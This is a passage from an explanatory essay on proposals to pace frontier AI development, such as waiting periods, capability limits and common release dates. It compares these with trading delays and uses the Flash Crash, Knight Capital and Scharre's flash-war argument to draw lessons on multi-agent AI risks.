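| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The gains are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Since all the estimates come from one forecasting model, their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

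In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had hoped for far more, "an extra year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a self-improving AI is six model generations away from dangerous capability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

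### Which AI delays reduce the reward for being first

A waiting period for every new model would work much like IEX's delay. If one developer finishes a model 60 days before its rival and both must wait 60 days, the first can still use its model in research 60 days before the second. But the rule slows both down and limits how fast the lead can compound.

The result changes if the rule covers only models that advance the industry's frontier. The rival's equally good model does not advance the frontier when it arrives, so the rival can use it immediately, on the day the first developer's wait ends. The first developer then loses its whole head start in using the new model for research. This version resembles TSX Alpha's delay, which holds up one side of the race and lets the other through. Amodei proposes to cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", which could describe either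 version of the rule.

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, and in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. A rule for all American companies would still leave out Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

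OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a limit on capability instead of a delay. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain levels until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text. This could reduce the reward for being first more than a waiting period does, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while its rivals catch up, much as early orders in a batch auction wait for later ones.

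*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit as one measure among several but warns that developers could game it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would worsen its perplexity score. Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses advances made after pre-training and is hard to compare between companies.

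### Common release dates

Regulators could also copy batch auctions more directly, for example by allowing developers to release new models only on certain common dates. As with news arriving between auctions, the chance that a lead matters would be the length of the lead divided by the time between dates. A 90-day lead would matter half the time if the dates were 180 days apart. For it to matter only a tenth of the time, they would have to be 900 days apart, or about two and a half years. An exchange can make its auction interval a thousand times longer than a typical lead and still keep investors waiting no more than about a hundredth of a second. In AI, leads last for months, so even a ratio of ten to one would keep a finished model off the market for 450 days on average.

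Dean Ball argues in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, which Willison quotes, that each week of delay shortens the few months in which a new model is profitable. This objection is strongest when one developer waits and its rivals don't. If everyone waits, the rivals' next models also come later, so the profitable period starts later but doesn't necessarily get shorter.

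Common release dates would also reduce revenue, however, because developers that released similar models on the same day would compete on price from the start, and none would have those profitable months to itself. Batch auctions are meant to remove the corresponding prize in trading, which pays mostly for a wasteful race, whereas part of the prize in AI pays for the model. Ball also notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services to practically the whole world, so long delays would put those investments at risk too.

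A rule about release dates would also not restrict internal research. A developer that finished a model early could immediately use it to build the next one, and its rivals might not find out how far ahead it was until the common release date.

### Hidden progress and pacing agreements

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how such secrecy affects an agreement to slow down. In its model, each of two developers chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between those two extremes. If the more advanced developer gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both developers' profits. Each developer's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

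When both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate of disaster from racing is lower than that, no agreement to keep pace with safety can last. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the rate of disaster is higher than this, slowing down is worthwhile whatever the rival does. If it is between the two amounts, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last. A company will then keep pace with safety if it expects its rival to do the same and to start racing in response to any cheating.

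That threat works only if the rival notices the cheating. If a model stays hidden for a period L before its release, a company can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival responds, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If safety advances at half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheater gains three months of full-speed progress. A longer gap between internal and public capabilities therefore makes it more attractive to break the agreement. Pacing fails with any gap when the danger is below the lower threshold, and can survive any gap when the danger is above the upper one. In the middle range, if the danger always stays below the upper threshold, pacing collapses once the gap exceeds a certain maximum.

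The model has only two companies, and nobody has measured α or β for real ones, so regulators can't use it to determine how many months of secrecy are too many. But it shows a serious flaw in common release dates, which are meant to weaken the race. With 900 days between dates, an AI model finished just after one of them could stay hidden for almost two and a half years, and that could make an agreement to slow the race harder to keep.

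Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in the companies, so that rivals learn of internal progress before a model is released. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry. The Accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, sets no limit on the speed of development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Evaluators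 could make a later pacing agreement easier to keep if they tell rivals how capable the unreleased models are. If they report only on a company's safety practices, its rivals will still learn of its progress too late to respond.

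## From trading accidents to the warning of a flash war

Scharre warns about what fast automated systems can do to each other before anyone can step in. His main example is the stock market's Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted little more than half an hour. His warning does not depend on whether the race for speed wastes money.

### The Flash Crash

Investors were already nervous that day about a possible government default in Europe. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official investigation, reports that standing offers to buy the main S&P 500 futures contract had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect against a fall in the shares it held. The company had spread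 an earlier sale of similar size over five hours, partly by hand. This time it relied entirely on a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. But they don't hold large positions for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 contracts they had built up. Their constant buying and reselling also raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, for example, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around three times as often, it sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has arrived.

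By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were mostly trading with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7% in roughly that time, and offers to buy shrank to $58 million.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the halt was triggered because a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price outside a preset range of six index points either way. During the halt, traders could send, change and cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them. It then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning, so the market briefly worked much like a batch auction. Prices steadied at once, and by 3:08 they were nearly back where they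 had started.

The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 and sold more contracts after the halt than before it. So if the halt ended the crash, it did so by giving buyers time to return. One episode isn't enough to prove that prices would have kept falling without the halt.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Some firms' trading systems shut down automatically because prices were moving so sharply, and other firms chose to withdraw. Each had good reason to stop, but so many left at once that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash, but they let many other trades at bad prices stand.

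High-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it", according to the 2014 revision of a working paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010). They often take the last few contracts available at the best price just before the price moves. On a calm day this makes the price move a few milliseconds sooner, but in a falling market it makes the price fall further.

The version published in 2017 leaves open who was to blame. It finds that the 16 most active traders behaved much as usual while prices fell. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they would not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to a theory in which one large sale can overwhelm the firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers, even without bad news. Speed plays no part in that theory, so fast trading was not the only cause of the crash. A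 crude program and a thin market also contributed.

### Knight Capital

In the other well-known accident, on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The accident did not depend on interaction between firms. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, describes how it happened.

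A technician had installed Knight's new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on.

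When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders without registering that it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in some shares and bets of $3.15 billion against others. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but Knight had no automatic control to stop its orders once losses or positions passed a limit. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

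Speed made this error expensive, but a second technician checking the servers could have caught it. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the fund's program and the trading firms' programs all worked roughly as designed. Testing any one program alone would not have revealed the danger, and the firms keep their programs secret from each other.

### How a war could start in a flash

Scharre's *Army of None* devotes a chapter to high-frequency trading as a possible parallel to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. According to a review by AI and Faith, he chose the comparison because both involve adversaries acting at high speed in complex surroundings they don't control. Scharre explained his reasoning in a talk about the book at the Carnegie Council in May 2018.

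A military that reacts faster has an advantage, so competition pushes its rivals to automate, even if they would rather not. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions, but faster.

As reactions speed up, people stop making individual decisions. This has already happened in the narrow area of air and missile defence, where at least 30 countries have systems with automatic modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle. Jamming adds to the pressure to automate, because a drone that loses contact with its operator can only follow the instructions already in its software.

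The automated systems of hostile countries would interact for the first time in a crisis. A military can test its weapons against its guesses about the enemy's systems, but not against the enemy's actual software. Each side's system could work as designed and the two could still produce an outcome neither side wanted, as happened with the trading programs in the Flash Crash.

"There is no referee to call time-out in war," Scharre said. His *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) also points out that after the crashes, regulators installed circuit breakers that can halt trading, but battlefields have none.

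A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast. Under the rule that American regulators introduced in June 2010, a share that moved by 10% within five minutes stopped trading nationwide for the next five. Such a rule needs someone who can watch the whole market and stop everyone at once. The Flash Crash shows why separate pauses by each firm are no substitute. Firms that switched off one by one left the others trading in an almost empty market, whereas prices steadied after the five-second halt, which covered every trader in the contract.

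Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards. No authority can halt two armies or undo the damage they have done. A trading firm that switches itself off only stops making money. A military could build a similar pause into its own weapons, but it would be defenceless during the pause if the enemy's weapons kept firing.

Scharre made a similar case in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but put more emphasis on how such a war would end. He expects automated fighting to spread over several decades, from missile defence to whole fronts with thousands of drones on each side. Commanders might then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in the play. He likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone could enforce one.

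In a summary of the interview, its host, Rodriguez, nonetheless lists circuit breakers among the measures Scharre considers vital. Without a referee, these would have to be limits that each country sets on its own systems or agrees on with rivals in advance. Both are weaker than a halt on an exchange, because each side has to trust that the other's weapons will stop too.

### What kind of race this is

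Scharre talks of an "arms race in speed", yet Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, says there is no AI arms race. The two statements are compatible. He rejects the idea that countries are trying to outspend each other on military AI; Rodriguez's summary puts AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He calls the contest an "adoption competition", over which military learns to use the technology well. The race in speed is about reaction times and could happen on a modest budget.

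He also thinks the phrase does harm. In a 2019 Foreign Affairs article, he argued that talk of a race could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems in a hurry, and that this is a greater danger to each of them than falling behind.

The flash-war argument is therefore about how fast deployed systems act, whereas the race between AI companies is about how fast developers build them. A cyberweapon that reacts in a millisecond poses the same danger of a flash war whether a country spent two years or twenty developing it. The two problems also need different remedies, because delaying the next AI model by 60 days does not slow the systems already in use, and a circuit breaker on those systems does not slow research. They are still connected, because a developer or a military that fears falling behind may rush and skip the tests that would have shown how its system behaves against others.

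### Objections to the trading comparison

Scharre concedes that physical weapons take time to travel, and called a flash war between them "probably not that plausible". A trading order reaches an exchange in microseconds, but a ship takes hours to reach its target and even a missile takes minutes. He imagined a Chinese robot trying to seize an American underwater drone that had instructions to shoot. The two might well exchange fire, but slowly enough for people to start reacting.

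Cyberspace is different because programs there can attack and respond within milliseconds. In a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, competing machines searched software for flaws, fixed those in their own and exploited those in their rivals', without human help. Electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's radio links, is similarly fast. Scharre expects automation to arrive faster in cyberspace than on the ground and considers the risks greater there, partly because food and fuel supplies now depend on the internet. But an exchange of cyberattacks becomes a shooting war only if somebody responds with physical force, and a person could still refuse to do so.

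The rules for responding determine whether an automated conflict escalates, and speed determines how far it escalates before anyone can stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two automated systems take turns attacking and each responds in 10 milliseconds. If each response is 10% stronger than the attack it answers, the attacks are almost 14,000 times as strong after one second and 100 responses. If each response is 10% weaker, the exchange has practically died out by then. Had the escalating responses come an hour apart, 100 of them would have taken about four days, and leaders could have intervened after the first few.

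A military can't make itself safe just by programming its systems to hit back more weakly than they were hit, because escalation depends on both sides' rules together. If one side responds at 90% of the strength of the last attack and the other at 130%, each full round is 17% stronger than the one before. Neither side knows the other's rule, so restraint by one lowers the risk without removing it. This interaction between the two sides' rules is the best part of Scharre's analogy, and it doesn't depend on how closely a war resembles a market.

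Commanders also have reasons that traders lack to keep control. Fast trading brings in money every day, and its worst result for the firm is bankruptcy. Militaries seldom fight a comparable enemy, so they have little proof that handing decisions to machines would help, and a mistake could start a war. Scharre said that the people most resistant to automation are often those in uniform. The US Navy shelved an experimental stealth drone, the X-47B, because its pilots didn't want it, and went on to develop a drone that refuels other aircraft, a job no pilot wanted.

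People are also better at following vague orders. Commanders can tell a soldier to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the soldier to work out what that means. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and saw no sense in an attack with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have discounted the alarm, although Rodriguez suggested that today's language models can take such context into account.

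These reasons for caution are strongest in peacetime. Scharre thinks militaries will ultimately adopt whatever works on the battlefield, and they may not find out what works until they are at war, when the pressure to copy a faster enemy is greatest. He also accepts that terrorist groups and other governments may not share the American officers' reluctance.

Prices could recover from the Flash Crash because the companies behind the shares were worth about as much as they had been that morning, so falling prices gave buyers a reason to step in. Kirilenko and colleagues (2014) judge that such events probably do little lasting damage to how financial markets function. A war has no comparable force to reverse it, because destruction is often permanent and gives the victim a reason to retaliate. Scharre's analogy therefore understates how bad a flash war could be. We also can't use the Flash Crash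 to estimate how likely a flash war is, because prices fell through sales and thinning demand, and nothing in the market corresponds to a government deciding whether to retaliate.

### Lessons for AI agents

The crash may be a closer guide to ordinary AI agents, programs that carry out tasks independently for companies and individuals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Flash Crash to support its claim that errors acceptable in one system can compound when many systems interact. According to the paper, developers test their AI systems mostly in isolation, although those systems will soon be dealing with each other. Systems that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops, as the fund's program did when it treated the traders' rapid reselling as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

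Making each agent do what its owner wants would not prevent this. Every program in the Flash Crash served its owner's purpose, and agents whose owners want different things can still conflict. Software is also easy to copy, so thousands of agents may share the same weakness and fail together. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents in groups, running open-ended simulations of how they affect each other, and learning from financial market regulation.

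Circuit breakers would be harder to copy than the tests. Agents act through many companies' websites and services, and no single computer handles all their actions the way an exchange's computer handles all the orders its traders send it. A developer can switch off its own agents, but if other systems have come to depend on them, a sudden shutdown could spread the disruption, much as the trading firms' withdrawals did in 2010.
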